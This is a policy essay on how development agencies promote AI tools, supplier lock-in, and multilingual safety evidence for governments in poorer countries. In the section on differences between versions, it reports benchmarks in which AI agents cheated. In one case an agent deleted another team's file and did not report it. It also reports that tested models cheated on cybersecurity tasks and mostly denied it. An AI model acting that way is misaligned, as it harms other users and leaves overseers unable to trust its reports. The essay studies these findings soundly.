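Digital wallets are a new version of something the agencies have promoted for years. Their support for artificial intelligence is more recent and more varied. The World Bank has an alliance with one AI company, Google. It also promotes a class of cheap tools that it calls "small AI", and it urges every developing country to prepare for AI in general. UNDP and the Gates Foundation also have AI programmes. Following an agency's advice commits a government to more when the agency recommends a supplier than when it recommends a class of tool or a goal.

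### The World Bank and Google

Google announced a partnership with the World Bank on 14 October 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Google and World Bank Partner on AI-Powered Services in Emerging Markets*. Google said it would combine its cloud computing and Gemini models with the Bank's knowledge of development to help governments build "Open Network Stacks" for farming, health care and skills training. People would be able to use the services in over 40 languages, even on simple devices.

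An open network is a marketplace that no single company runs. The Google version uses the Beckn protocol, a free standard for the messages that buyers and sellers exchange. For example, a farmer could ask aloud in Hindi to hire a seed drill. A Gemini agent turns her words into a standard message and sends it across the network. The machine owners' software replies in the same format, and the agent reads her the offers. The network can handle loans, crop prices and advice in the same way. Google Cloud (2025) says that its free software, Beckn Onix, cuts the time needed to set up a network from four or five months to as little as 45 minutes.

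Google's charitable arm gave US$10 million to Networks for Humanity, a non-profit that develops the Beckn network. AVPN's *Networks for Humanity* names the non-profit's leaders as Nandan Nilekani, who ran Aadhaar, and Pramod Varma, another architect of India's digital public infrastructure. Unlike Aadhaar, Beckn needs no central register of fingerprints, and nobody has to use it to collect food rations.

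The model for the alliance was a pilot in Uttar Pradesh, an Indian state of 240 million people. In December 2024 the World Bank (2024) announced UP-AGREES, a US$325.1 million farming project there meant to benefit one million producers. Less than four weeks later, CIO Insider's *Google Cloud Partners with UP Government to Launch Open Network for Agriculture* (2025) reported that the state and Google Cloud were launching a farming network based on Gemini. Google did this work for free.

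### What the pilot measured

When Google announced the alliance, it said the pilot had helped "thousands" of smallholders increase their profits. Three weeks later, Google Cloud said the network had "engaged" over 12,800 farmers and helped them become more profitable. That number is about 1.3 per cent of the million producers the Bank's project is meant to reach.

Google Cloud did not define "engaged" or say how much profits had risen, and neither company statement compares these farmers with anyone else. Farmers who try a new phone service early are probably better connected and more commercially minded than their neighbours, so their profits might have risen anyway. A good harvest or a higher crop price would also have raised profits. The claim could still be true, but a finance minister in another country could not use it to estimate the network's effect there.

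The statements also give no error rate for the advice in any language. If a million farmers each asked ten questions a season and 2 per cent of the answers were wrong, they would get 200,000 wrong answers. Most would do little harm, but a wrong pesticide dose can destroy a family's crop. Even so, a 2 per cent error rate might be much better than that of the advice farmers get now, which often comes from the dealer who sells the pesticide. Nobody can tell without measuring both. The World Bank's project text provides for a telephone helpline for farmers' questions. If people staff it, the state could put the same questions to the helpline and to the agent and have agronomists mark the answers.

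The Bank's own account of Uttar Pradesh contains better figures, but they come from a farming method that doesn't require AI. The World Bank (2026) quotes a farmer, Surja Devi, whose rice yield more than doubled to 9 tonnes per hectare, and another who cut costs by up to 10,000 rupees per hectare. Both had switched to direct seeded rice, which is sown straight into the field instead of being raised as seedlings in a nursery first. The article also describes the project's digital platform, UP-AGRIVERSE, and names Google as a partner, but gives no results for it. A reader could easily credit AI with the farmers' gains. When the Bank defended its $11 billion figure for Aadhaar, it also relied partly on results from a different system, the Andhra Pradesh smartcards.

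Paschal Donohoe, a managing director of the Bank, visited the project in August 2026, more than 19 months after the launch. *From Science to Scale* (2026), by IRRI, the rice research institute that advises the project, quotes Pratyush Pandey, the state official in charge of the digital work. He said "our goal is to bring" prices, forecasts, soil information and expert advice together on one platform. The remark is weak evidence that the platform was unfinished, since he may only have been explaining its purpose to the visitors, but it does suggest that the state was still some way from a finished model for other countries to copy.

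### Which countries have joined

Google was already describing the model as finished by then. In February 2026 James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google, told a summit in India that the company and the Bank were taking the blueprint "to countries from Brazil to Nigeria, Ethiopia, and Kenya". According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *AI for Social Good Using Technology to Create Real-World Impact* (2026), he said that the network was "now a global architecture" and that the tools in Uttar Pradesh had had a measurable impact, but he did not give the measurements.

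Manyika's list is better evidence of where Google wants to work than of what those four governments have agreed to. The World Bank's side of the expansion runs mainly through AgriConnect, which aims to connect 300 million small farmers to markets, finance and services by 2030. The Bank has pledged to double its yearly investment in agribusiness to US$9 billion, and it lists "small AI" tools among the things AgriConnect will pay for, alongside rural roads and education. In *One year into AgriConnect*, Jagwani names Google and the chemicals company Bayer as partners, along with three development institutions.

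Ten countries, half of them in Africa, had agreed AgriConnect compacts, or national plans, by September 2026. Angola's centres on a 1,300-kilometre railway, while Togo's combines digital registers of farmers with insurance and credit guarantees. The compacts do not commit countries to Gemini, but they bring agriculture ministries into a programme in which Google is the only technology company among the named partners. That will probably help Google when those ministries buy AI.

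### How far this favours one supplier

Google Cloud says that governments can use Gemini "or any AI model of their choice" with its software, and Manyika said the networks must stay open and decentralised. In principle, a ministry could take the network and reject the model, but the pilot ran on Gemini, and the people who know how to repeat it work for Google or its partners. Like MOSIP, Google offers free software and a quick start, but the foundations behind MOSIP had no ID system to sell, whereas Google sells both the cloud service and the model.

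Google also promotes its products to governments without the Bank. According to *Africa's AI Opportunity* (Murito, 2026), it supports AI training for 50,000 Ethiopian officials and is offering free versions of Gemini for education through the African Union, starting in seven countries. In the same month, Google opened a US$30 million fund for non-profits and universities that build AI for governments (Google, 2026). Ministries can now get training and free software from a supplier as well as from an agency.

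Murito, who handles Google's government relations in sub-Saharan Africa, says the alliance will help African countries set up networks "in months, not years". He thinks the greatest risk is "missed use", meaning the loss of the good that AI could do. This is a serious argument where a district has no agricultural adviser, because farmers there would often get no answer otherwise, even an imperfect one. But the same argument would justify almost any launch date, and Google earns more when more people use its models. Spending a few months counting the models' wrong answers would delay the benefit only a little.

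### AI companies in clinics and classrooms

The Gates Foundation has also chosen a specific supplier, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. In January 2026 the two announced Horizon 1000, a US$50 million commitment of money and technology. It aims to bring AI tools to 1,000 primary care clinics in Africa and the communities around them by 2028, beginning in Rwanda.

Before this announcement, Korom and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied an AI tool in 15 Nairobi clinics run by Penda Health, a private company. The tool, built on an OpenAI model, checked clinicians' records as they wrote them and warned them when it detected a possible mistake. Across nearly 40,000 visits, clinicians with the tool made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors than colleagues without it. Patients in the two groups reported getting better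 at similar rates.

This study is much stronger evidence than anything Google has published about Uttar Pradesh, because it has a comparison group and a count of mistakes. But OpenAI helped run it, and the clinics belonged to one urban company with electronic records and managers who pushed staff to use the tool. The results may not hold in a rural clinic with one nurse and an unreliable connection. The study supports trying similar tools in Rwanda, provided that someone counts the errors there too.

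The World Bank has tested a commercial chatbot in schools. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone et al., 2025) reports on a six-week after-school programme in Edo State, Nigeria, where secondary pupils used Microsoft Copilot under a teacher's guidance. Pupils chosen at random to attend scored 0.31 standard deviations higher on a final test than those who were not, enough to move an average pupil to about the 62nd percentile. The comparison group had no after-school programme, so the trial does not show how much the chatbot, the extra hours, the computer and the teacher each contributed. A third group with the same hours and teacher but no AI would have separated these effects.

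### "Small AI" as a class of tool

The World Bank's most frequent public message about AI is its support for small AI, which *Small AI, Big Impact* (World Bank, 2026) describes as practical, affordable tools that run on everyday devices and solve specific local problems. Ajay Banga, the Bank's president, made the case for it at a technology summit in Singapore in May 2026. Daily Excelsior's *World Bank chief backs ‘Small AI’ for farmers, rural communities* (2026) reports his examples of a farmer in Uttar Pradesh who photographs a diseased leaf and receives advice, and a nurse in Indonesia who sends a picture of a rash to a network of clinics. Donohoe repeated the message in October, according to *World Bank backs ‘small AI’ for developing countries* (Stan, 2026).

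The reasoning is sound on cost. About 2.2 billion people are offline, and many others have old phones and poor connections. A tool that needs a new phone and a fast connection will not reach them. Endorsing a class of tools also leaves a government free to choose among suppliers. In the Indian state of Maharashtra, the Bank supports an open-source, multilingual farm adviser with the EkStep Foundation, a non-profit that Nilekani co-founded.

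A result for one small tool does not carry over to another. The Bank's brief cites pest diagnosis from photographs, portable screening for tuberculosis, and AI tutors whose pupils gained the equivalent of an extra year of school. The World Health Organization has reviewed tuberculosis screening software, but most farm and teaching tools have had no such review. A ministry that hears the three examples together may assume the evidence is equally good for all of them.

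"Small" also covers two different arrangements. A compact model can run on the phone itself without a connection, or a cheap phone can send questions to a very large model in a data centre. The farming network in Uttar Pradesh seems to work the second way, since it launched on Gemini, and the Bank calls its AI small too. A model stored on a phone stays the same until someone updates it, so earlier test results still apply until then. A company can change a model in its data centre at any time, and a ministry may not notice until the answers change.

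The Statesman's *Developed UP will be basis of developed India* reports that Banga also wants the data these tools collect to serve as a credit history. He said that a farmer's records of crop disease, fertiliser, weather warnings and payments would lead to cheaper loans and more investors, and he called this a "virtuous loop". It could help farmers whom banks now refuse because they have no records. But a lender that sees a farmer has asked about blight three times may charge her more, and some farmers will stop asking once they realise this. Aadhaar acquired many uses after its launch, and the Bank's president is proposing a second use for this data while the first is still new.

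### Jordan's formula for choosing who gets cash

The Bank has supported automated decisions in welfare for longer than it has promoted small AI. In Jordan it helped finance Takaful, a cash transfer programme run by the government's National Aid Fund. The fund first rejects applicants who fail basic eligibility rules. An algorithm then uses 57 social and economic indicators to rank the remaining households by how poor they appear to be, and the fund uses the ranking to help decide who is paid.

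Governments use formulas of this kind when they cannot check incomes directly, usually because most people work informally. Statisticians start from a survey that recorded what households spend, find out which visible traits go with higher spending, and give each trait a weight:

estimated spending = base + (weight 1 × trait 1) + (weight 2 × trait 2) + …

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the formula starts at 300 dinars a month, adds 60 for owning a car and 40 for high electricity use, and the programme pays families whose estimate is below 350. One family spends 280 dinars, but it keeps an old van to fetch water and has an inefficient refrigerator. The formula puts it at 400, so it gets nothing. Its neighbours spend 340 and have neither, so the formula puts them at 300 and the programme pays them. The weights can be right on average and still rank these two families in the wrong order.

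Human Rights Watch, an international campaign group, interviewed applicants for its June 2023 report on Takaful, *Automated Neglect*, and concluded that the ranking was leaving out people who were going hungry and falling into debt. Water and electricity use were poor guides to income, partly because poorer families often have older appliances that use more power. The formula also considered household size but counted only Jordanian citizens. Jordanian women cannot normally pass their nationality to their children, so a woman married to a foreigner appeared to have a smaller family than she did. Better statistics would not fix this, because the rule itself excludes non-citizens.

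Human Rights Watch wanted the Bank to support universal benefits instead, such as a payment for every child. The Bank has long argued for targeting because poor countries have little to spend. If a budget can give 100 dinars a month to a tenth of households, spreading it over all households gives each one 10. A poor family that the formula selects receives ten times as much under targeting, and one that it misses gets nothing instead of 10 dinars. Which is better depends on how often the formula misses poor families, so that rate is the figure to publish before a launch. Supporters of universal benefits reply that a scheme that includes the middle class tends to win a larger budget, which may be true but takes years to show.

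Takaful's formula is simple by current standards and could probably run on a spreadsheet. But it is the closest precedent for what the agencies now support, because it lets software affect who receives public money. People wrongly left out had little way to find out why, and they would have the same problem with a more accurate model that nobody could explain to them.

### Readiness: loans, strategies and advice

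The broadest endorsement is of AI as a goal. At the launch of the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026), the Bank's chief economist, Indermit Gill, said that AI had thrown developing economies "a lifeline, and they should seize it" (Asharq Al-Awsat, *World Bank Calls on Developing Countries to Embrace AI for Better Governance*, 2026). The report advises countries to adopt existing tools, adapt them to local languages and needs, and only later try to advance the technology themselves. According to one of its headings, AI can do in a decade what might otherwise take a century. The 2016 edition, which carried the $11 billion claim, was much more cautious about technology overall.

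The new edition is more careful in its details. It attributes the gains visible so far in public services largely to predictive AI, which estimates one thing, such as tomorrow's rain or the chance that an X-ray shows disease. Testers can compare a forecast with the weather. The alliance with Google mostly offers generative AI, which writes an answer to any question, and checking those answers takes an expert in the subject and the language. Much of the best evidence is therefore about a different technology from the one in the Bank's largest announcement.

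The report also notes that a few companies control the most advanced models, and it advises countries to avoid deeper dependence on any single supplier. The Bank had allied itself with Google ten months earlier. The two positions are compatible if governments actually switch between models on the open networks, but so far the Bank's main example uses one model.

It is hard to say how much money supports the goal. The World Bank reports a record US$6 billion in digital lending across more than 60 projects, and names AI readiness as one of four areas of work. Much of the rest concerns internet access. The total also leaves out some AI lending, since the Uttar Pradesh platform belongs to a farming project. Paul (2026), in *World Bank launches first digital strategy to expand internet access*, reports that the Bank now has a digital strategy that includes AI adoption, so later accounts may be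 clearer.

UNDP's work is also mostly about readiness. It set up the AI Hub for Sustainable Development with the Italian government to connect African AI developers with computing power, partners and investors. The hub opened in Rome in June 2025. This is closer to industrial policy than to recommending a system. It puts little pressure on ministries, and the developers it helps could become alternatives to the large American suppliers.

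Governments are already using AI without waiting for this advice. The World Bank's *How are governments using AI?* surveyed 60 economies in 2026 and found that most governments used AI in some form. The Philippines uses it to identify taxpayers who may be declaring too little, and the Democratic Republic of Congo uses it to help mark state examinations. But 44 per cent of governments' internal use was by individual officials doing small tasks such as summarising a document. Among low-income governments, 58 per cent named the lack of AI policies as an obstacle. Many of their officials are therefore already using AI tools that neither a development agency nor their own ministry has assessed.

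## Whether AI could be locked in as digital ID was

Some features of Aadhaar became very hard to change before India understood their effects. The argument that the same could happen with the AI systems agencies now back has four premises.

1. An agency's endorsement makes governments adopt a technology sooner or more widely.
2. Early adoption fixes the design, because changing it later costs too much.
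3. People learn how safe the design is only after that point.
4. AI resembles digital ID in these respects.

The digital ID record only partly supports the first three premises. India, for example, would struggle to replace Aadhaar's single number but replaced the matching software without much trouble. The risk of lock-in for AI therefore depends partly on which parts of a system are hard to replace, like the number, and which are easier to replace, like the software.

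### Who makes the argument, and who disputes it

This chain is an inference from the ID record, but several writers have argued for or against parts of it. According to the World Bank's own programme for Africa's digital economy, dependence on foreign software vendors limits flexibility and slows innovation, as Njaaga reported in *World Bank* (2026). That warning covers proprietary software in general. Gartner (2026), a consultancy, predicts that 35 per cent of countries will be locked into region-specific AI platforms by 2027, up from 5 per cent. Gartner sells advice on such choices, so its forecast is weak evidence, but the mechanism it describes is plausible. These platforms rely on proprietary data about the local context, and governments choose them partly to get away from American suppliers, so a country could lock itself in while trying to become independent.

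The Bank's economists think the greater danger is delay. The World Bank's *AI offers lifeline to developing economies in an era of weak growth* (2026) quotes Gaurav Nayyar, who directed the *World Development Report 2026*, as saying that "the window to get this right is narrow". He argues that countries that invest now in power, connectivity, skills and institutions will be able to adopt AI and adapt it to their needs. This is a good argument for power lines and training, which stay useful whichever model a country picks, but it gives little guidance on how fast a ministry should commit to a particular model.

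Khene and Zaber (2025), researchers at the Institute of Development Studies in Britain, cast some doubt on the first premise in *Beyond digital rights*. They worry that development bodies keep reacting to events while technology companies and powerful governments decide where AI goes. If they are right, an agency's endorsement may matter less for AI than it did for digital ID. Google's direct offers of training and free software to African governments also suggest this. But agencies and foundations can still decide which tool a particular clinic gets, as the Gates Foundation did when it joined with OpenAI to equip 1,000 clinics.

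### Why a model's safety is hard to state

A safety property is a testable claim about how a system behaves under stated conditions. One example is the claim that the matching software that checks new Aadhaar enrolments wrongly matches two different people about 7 times in a trillion comparisons. The software does one task, everyone agrees on what counts as an error, and the error rate does not depend on which language a person speaks. The claim stays roughly true until the authority changes the software or the quality of the scans.

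Fingerprint checks were less consistent once they reached the ration shops, where failure rates varied widely from place to place. But they always failed in the same way, by rejecting someone they should have accepted.

A language model can give a wrong dose, refuse a harmless question, explain how to commit a crime, or take a dishonest shortcut in a task it carries out by itself. How often it does each depends on the version, the language, the task, the settings, and how people access it. A claim that "Gemini is safe for farmers" leaves out both the type of failure and these conditions.

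### Differences between versions

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record that the AI security company launched in December 2026, shows how much the version matters. One of its tests measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The company runs each model through 25 scenarios and repeats each variant five times, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). In one scenario, an agent asked to free up space in a shared file store deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

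Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0 per cent of runs. Gemini 4 Hydrogen, whose results Gray Swan dates six days earlier, cheated in 18.6 per cent, and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 per cent. A ministry that hears of the World Bank's alliance with Google over Gemini models therefore learns almost nothing about how often its own agent would cheat. A chatbot that only answers questions has fewer chances to cheat than these agents did, but the farming network in Uttar Pradesh uses an agent that deals with machine owners' software for a farmer.

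*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), by a Google team, measures a more basic property, whether a model gets easy questions right every time. It has 544 questions in groups of four close variants. One asks how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The team put each question to each model six times and estimated the chance that the model would get all four variants right on four tries each, which takes 16 correct answers in a row. The five best models were right 96 to 98 per cent of the time on a single try, but their estimated chance of getting all 16 right averaged only 86 per cent.

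If a model that is right 97 per cent of the time made its mistakes at random, its chance of 16 correct answers would be

0.97¹⁶ ≈ 0.61

The real figure is higher because the mistakes cluster on certain questions. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on every try, and a tester who asks such a question once will catch the error. The other half came from questions that a model sometimes got right, so a test in the capital can miss these errors and they can appear later in a village.

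These rates are not estimates of performance in everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had already got wrong. People answered 91 per cent of the original questions correctly on a single try, fewer than the best models did. But 73 per cent of the models' errors were about what was in a picture, such as miscounting objects or misjudging a position. This weakness matters for the examples the World Bank's president uses to promote small AI, which depend on reading photographs.

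No single ranking covers both tests. According to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on Gray Swan's results, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 4.1 per cent of runs, about half the rate of Gemini 4 Neon. However, Neon was much more consistent on the easy questions.

| Model | Easy questions, right on one try | Easy questions, right every time | Runs in which the agent cheated |
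|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 0.8% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 8.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 92.5% | 68.9% | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 87.1% | 56.8% | 62.8% |

### Settings, and changes made from a distance

The same version can also behave differently depending on how much a customer pays. Many models have a setting for how long they reason before they answer, and longer reasoning costs more. Gemini 3.6 Flash passed the strict test on 44.7 per cent of the groups at high effort and 8.0 per cent at minimal effort. Low effort recovered most of the difference, so a ministry need not buy the most expensive setting. But if it turns reasoning off to save money, the model will perform much worse than it did in the published results.

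Suppliers can also replace a model without the customer doing anything. In June and July 2026, Kelly and colleagues used the newly released Gemini 3.5 Flash to check variants of their questions as they wrote them. Before the final tests, which they published in November, Google withdrew that model and sent its traffic to Gemini 3.6 Flash, so the researchers had to leave 3.5 Flash out of their results. A government whose software still called 3.5 Flash would have received answers from a model it might never have tested. The new model may well have been better on average, but it could still have been worse at one task in one language.

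Agencies that use fingerprint software can normally decide when it changes. India's identity authority, for example, chose when to bring in its new matching platform and could compare it with the old one first.

### Differences between languages

Most safety testing happens in English. The gap between English and other languages varies so much that a single figure for it would mislead.

*Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports how government testing bodies from nine jurisdictions, including Kenya, tested two models in ten languages. Human readers judged whether each model dealt acceptably with requests that touched on crime, privacy and attempts to trick it. Both models' results in every language were within about 10 to 15 per cent of their English results, and both handled privacy requests worse in English than in some other languages. In Kiswahili,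 however, the two models differed by up to 31 percentage points. Vij and colleagues keep the results anonymous, so a Kenyan ministry can learn that one of the models is much worse in Kiswahili but not which one.

*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) tested how Llama 3.1, an older open model small enough to run on a good laptop, answered harmful requests. It reports no unsafe answers to 75 requests in English, but 35 unsafe answers to 375 requests (9.3 per cent) in Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. Zero in 75 is compatible with a true rate of 4 or 5 per cent, so it does not prove that the model is safe in English. The difference is probably real, but some of the labels behind it had not been checked by a Yoruba speaker.

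These tests measure whether a model helps someone do harm, but a sick person needs to know whether its advice is right. Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues (2026), in *Safety That Does Not Transfer*, put twelve questions about malaria, sickle cell disease and tuberculosis to six models in English and in Hausa, which tens of millions of people speak in northern Nigeria and the Sahel. In one question, a tuberculosis patient who feels well two months into a six-month treatment asks whether to stop. Two Hausa speakers marked the answers against Nigeria's national guidelines, from 2 for correct down to −1 for harmful.

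Five small models that can run offline fell from an average score of 1.57 in English to −0.03 in Hausa. Two of them had extra medical training, which did not help. Llama sometimes answered in Swahili. A large Gemini model, accessed over the internet, fell only from 2.00 to 1.75 and gave no harmful answers in either language. The study has only 128 answers, and the two markers at first agreed poorly on which ones were harmful, but both rated the large model far above the small ones.

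This complicates the World Bank's message about small AI. Asharq Al-Awsat quotes the Bank's chief economist as saying that developing countries "do not need large models or big data centers" to benefit. That may hold for spotting a leaf disease, but for medical use in Hausa, the small models were the dangerous ones. A ministry may therefore have to choose between a worse model that it controls and a better one that its supplier can change at any time.

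The choice of version matters among small models too. *MAM-AI* (2026) describes a prototype assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar. Its developers used AI judges to compare two Google models of the same size. They found that Gemma 3n was more helpful but made confident mistakes about drugs and doses. Gemma 4 was about twice as safe, so they chose it. The assistant works only in English, although people in Zanzibar speak Swahili.

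*IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) gave ten models the same 500 prompts in 12 South Asian languages and used another model to label each answer as safe, unsafe, ambiguous or a refusal. All 12 versions of a prompt got the same label only 12.8 per cent of the time, but this is weaker evidence of inconsistency than it seems, because a single differing label counts as disagreement. If each label independently had an 84 per cent chance of being the usual one for that prompt, all 12 would agree about 12 per cent of the time. Some of the variation also came from the labelling model, which agreed with human markers only moderately well. The differences between models were easier to interpret. One gave unsafe answers 49.5 per cent of the time, while another gave safe ones 84 per cent of the time.

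### Whether the evidence comes too late

The third premise fits AI less well than these results might suggest. Gabriel and colleagues found a serious problem using twelve questions, their translations and two readers. A health ministry could run a similar test before signing a contract. India, by contrast, could not measure its digital ID system's rate of false matches until it had tens of millions of enrolments.

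Rare errors take longer to rule out. A rule of thumb in statistics is that someone who checks *n* answers and finds none harmful can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate of harmful answers is below 3/*n*. To show that fewer than 1 answer in 10,000 is harmful, a state would have to check about 30,000 answers without finding a harmful one. Doing this in three languages would mean checking 90,000 answers, which would take 3,000 hours at two minutes each. Ten agronomists could finish in about two months, a small cost for a project the size of the one in Uttar Pradesh. If farmers asked 10 million questions a season, a rate of 1 in 10,000 would still mean 1,000 harmful answers.

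Using an AI judge would save much of that time but lower the quality. Vij and colleagues found that their AI judge disagreed with human readers on 15 per cent of answers in Telugu, the main language of Andhra Pradesh. Asking a model about its own conduct cannot replace testing it. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute caught all five models it tested cheating on cybersecurity tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked.

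The larger problem with AI is that results go out of date. The agronomists' two months of work would describe one version of the model, and the supplier might replace it before they finished. A government can have measurements of AI early, but it has to keep paying for new ones, whereas the crucial measurements of digital ID arrived late but stayed useful for years.

Some harms come late because they depend on how people change their behaviour. Nobody can test in advance whether nurses will stop checking a tool that is usually right, or whether lenders will start using the questions farmers ask an AI tool against them. Collingridge's dilemma applies to these harms much as it did to the spread of Aadhaar's number.

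### How easily a government can switch models

Replacing a model can be simple. Kelly and colleagues sent the same questions to models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, and a ministry whose software uses a standard format for requests could do the same. When Google switched from one Flash model to another, its customers did not have to rebuild anything. Chatham House, a British think tank, argues that digital public infrastructure shows the need to design for interoperability and openness from the start. A government that did so could change its AI supplier far more cheaply than India could change its ID number.

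Ministries also have a reason to switch because the price of a given level of AI performance has been falling fast. A ministry that waits a year can usually buy the same quality for less. If the price halves every year, a ministry that signs for three years at today's price pays 3 times the current annual price, while one that buys each year at the going rate pays 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 1.75 times. The first ministry overpays by about 70 per cent, so it has a strong reason to leave when the contract ends. In ordinary lock-in, the customer's reasons to leave weaken over time.

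Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, offer another way out of lock-in. No supplier can change or withdraw a copy that a government has already stored. But according to InternetUA, Gray Swan found open models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot among the worst for cheating. Large open models also need data-centre chips that many governments would have to rent from foreign companies.

Switching to an open model also lowers quality more for poorer countries. *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) compares models on seven kinds of task. In English, Google's open model Gemma 3 scored 79.5 and OpenAI's closed GPT-4.1 scored 81.0. Across 14 African languages, Gemma 3 averaged 52.6 and GPT-4.1 averaged 67.0. A British ministry could have switched to the open model with little loss of quality, but a ministry working in Hausa or Wolof would probably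 have noticed the difference at once.

These models are old, and the gap may have narrowed. Nayyar told The National (2026) that models trained from scratch on local languages now do better in those languages than some other models. That would help countries whose languages have enough text to train on. Azime and colleagues found that African languages together made up less than 0.5 per cent of the documents in one large collection of web text, compared with 13.3 per cent for Russian alone.

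Switching models also means testing again. The developers in Zanzibar had to rewrite their instructions to the model to recover some of the helpfulness they lost by choosing Gemma 4. The change itself may take an afternoon, but checking that the new model gives safe doses takes much longer. A ministry that skips the check can switch quickly, but it risks leaving errors unnoticed.

On balance, the second premise seems wrong for the model itself. A model is much more like India's matching software than like its number.

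### What stays when the model goes

Other parts of an AI system could become as hard to remove as Aadhaar's number, most clearly the links between databases. The World Economic Forum (2026) describes a nurse whose AI agent works on top of digital identity, payments and health records that she can call up with the patient's consent. UNDP's *Bridging AI and DPI for Long-term Development* encourages countries still building such infrastructure to design it for wider use from the outset, with safeguards. SFLC.in, an Indian digital rights group, notes in its critical article *DPI* that a government white paper of December 2025 also called for integrating AI with India's digital public infrastructure.

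An AI agent that can see a person's health record, payments and land title needs a way to tell that they belong to the same person, and the easiest is a single ID number across all three. The government can replace the model, but the new one will need the same links, and each new use gives ministries another reason to keep the number. AI could therefore make digital ID harder to change even if AI stays easy to change. I think this is the most direct connection between the two technologies, and it does not depend on a model behaving badly.

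The first supplier may also keep the records that the service produces. After two years, a farming network would hold millions of real questions, with corrections from agronomists. A new supplier would need them to test and adapt its model. If the contract leaves these records with the old supplier, the ministry can switch but has to start again without them. Gartner describes roughly this mechanism.

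Staff are harder to bring back than data. Suppose a state closes its farmers' helpline because an AI agent answers most of the calls. Two years later the supplier doubles its price, or a new version starts to give bad advice in Awadhi, a language of Uttar Pradesh. The state can buy another model, but it has no staff to answer calls in the meantime or to check the new model's answers. South Africa's social security agency was in much the same position with its payments contract. No government seems to have been in that position with AI advice yet.

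Laws and past decisions can also tie a government to a model's outputs. Jordan's cash programme ranks families with a formula. If a country replaced such a formula with a better one that agreed with the old one on 95 per cent of a million households, 50,000 would get a different decision. Some would lose money they relied on, and others could ask why they had gone without it for years. The ministry would have to reopen old cases or defend a ranking it had just abandoned. It might reasonably keep the old formula, even though the new one would be easy to install.

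### Shared errors

When many governments use one model, they also share its mistakes. Suppose ten countries each have a separate system for pesticide advice, and each system has a 1 in 20 chance of making a serious mistake in any season. On average, one country has a problem every two seasons, and the chance that all ten fail at once is about 1 in 10 trillion. If all ten use the same model and it makes the same mistakes everywhere, the average is the same, but nothing goes wrong in 19 seasons out of 20, and in the other all ten countries give farmers the same bad advice.

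The second arrangement is worse for a region that needs its neighbours' harvests when its own fails. The mistake may also last longer, because no neighbouring country gets a different answer to raise suspicion. But one correction reaches everyone, as with MOSIP's common code. Real cases will fall between the two, because a model that is wrong in Hausa may be right in Swahili.

Choosing different suppliers helps less than one would expect. In one group of four spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models that Kelly and colleagues tested failed the same variant. The 18 models got that variant wrong on 78 of 108 tries, but got the other three wrong only 11 times in total. Models from competing companies therefore often fail on the same questions, perhaps because they learn from similar text and images. A ministry that checks one model's answers with another will catch some errors, but fewer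 than if the two failed independently.

Shared advice can cause trouble even when it is correct. A farmer may do well if a model tells her that tomatoes will fetch a good price, but if a million farmers get the same advice in the same week, they will all bring tomatoes to market together and the price will fall. Testing the model's answers before launch would not have caught this problem, because the test would have marked the answer as right.

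## Whether agencies should wait for safety evidence, and what conditions they could set

A few months of testing can reveal many of an AI model's errors before a ministry offers it to the public, though it won't reveal every harm. Whether the ministry should wait for the results depends on what people would lose by waiting and how much damage a faulty system would do before somebody withdrew it.

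### What people lose while a ministry waits

Sub-Saharan Africa has two physicians for every 10,000 people, compared with 41 in the European Union. Raj Kumar argues in the *Stanford Social Innovation Review* that training cannot close this gap quickly enough and that AI could let community health workers diagnose people at home. Stop TB Partnership's *Closing the Gap on Childhood TB in Zambia* reports that an estimated 59,000 people in Zambia had tuberculosis in 2020, but health services diagnosed and reported only 40,726 of them. A tool that found a tenth of the other 18,000 or so would have brought about 1,800 people into treatment.

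Kunal Walia, a partner at the consultancy Dalberg Advisors, argues in NextBillion's *Financing AI Transformation in LMICs* that development banks work too slowly. He writes that their large projects typically take more than two years from approval to first use, and that they should take six to twelve months because AI performance doubles every seven months. This is a good reason to cut paperwork but a weaker reason to skip tests, because if models improve that fast, a ministry that waits a year also gets a better model. Walia also warns that decisions about who stores the data and controls the models are "costly and difficult to reverse".

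The case for delay is that a faulty system can leave people worse off than no system, as Jharkhand's fingerprint rule did. The danger is greatest when the new system replaces something that works. A clinic with nobody who can read an X-ray may benefit from even an imperfect tool, so a year's wait does far more harm there than at a welfare office that already pays most of the right people.

### A five-year example

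Suppose that a system would be worth 100 a year to a country over five years if it is sound. There is a 20 per cent chance that it has a serious fault, which comes to light after two years, when the government withdraws it. Until then the faulty system does harm worth 300 a year, and reversing it costs another 500, for instance to reopen offices and correct records. Adopting now is worth

0.8 × (5 × 100) − 0.2 × (2 × 300 + 500) = 400 − 220 = 180

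If the government instead waits a year for a perfect test that costs 10, it gets four years of benefit from a sound system and never launches a faulty one:

0.8 × (4 × 100) − 10 = 310

Now suppose that the harm is only 100 a year and reversal is free. Waiting is still worth 310, but adopting now is worth more:

0.8 × (5 × 100) − 0.2 × (2 × 100) = 400 − 40 = 360

Other assumptions give these results:

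| Harm per year | Cost of reversal | Other change | Adopt now | Wait a year and test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
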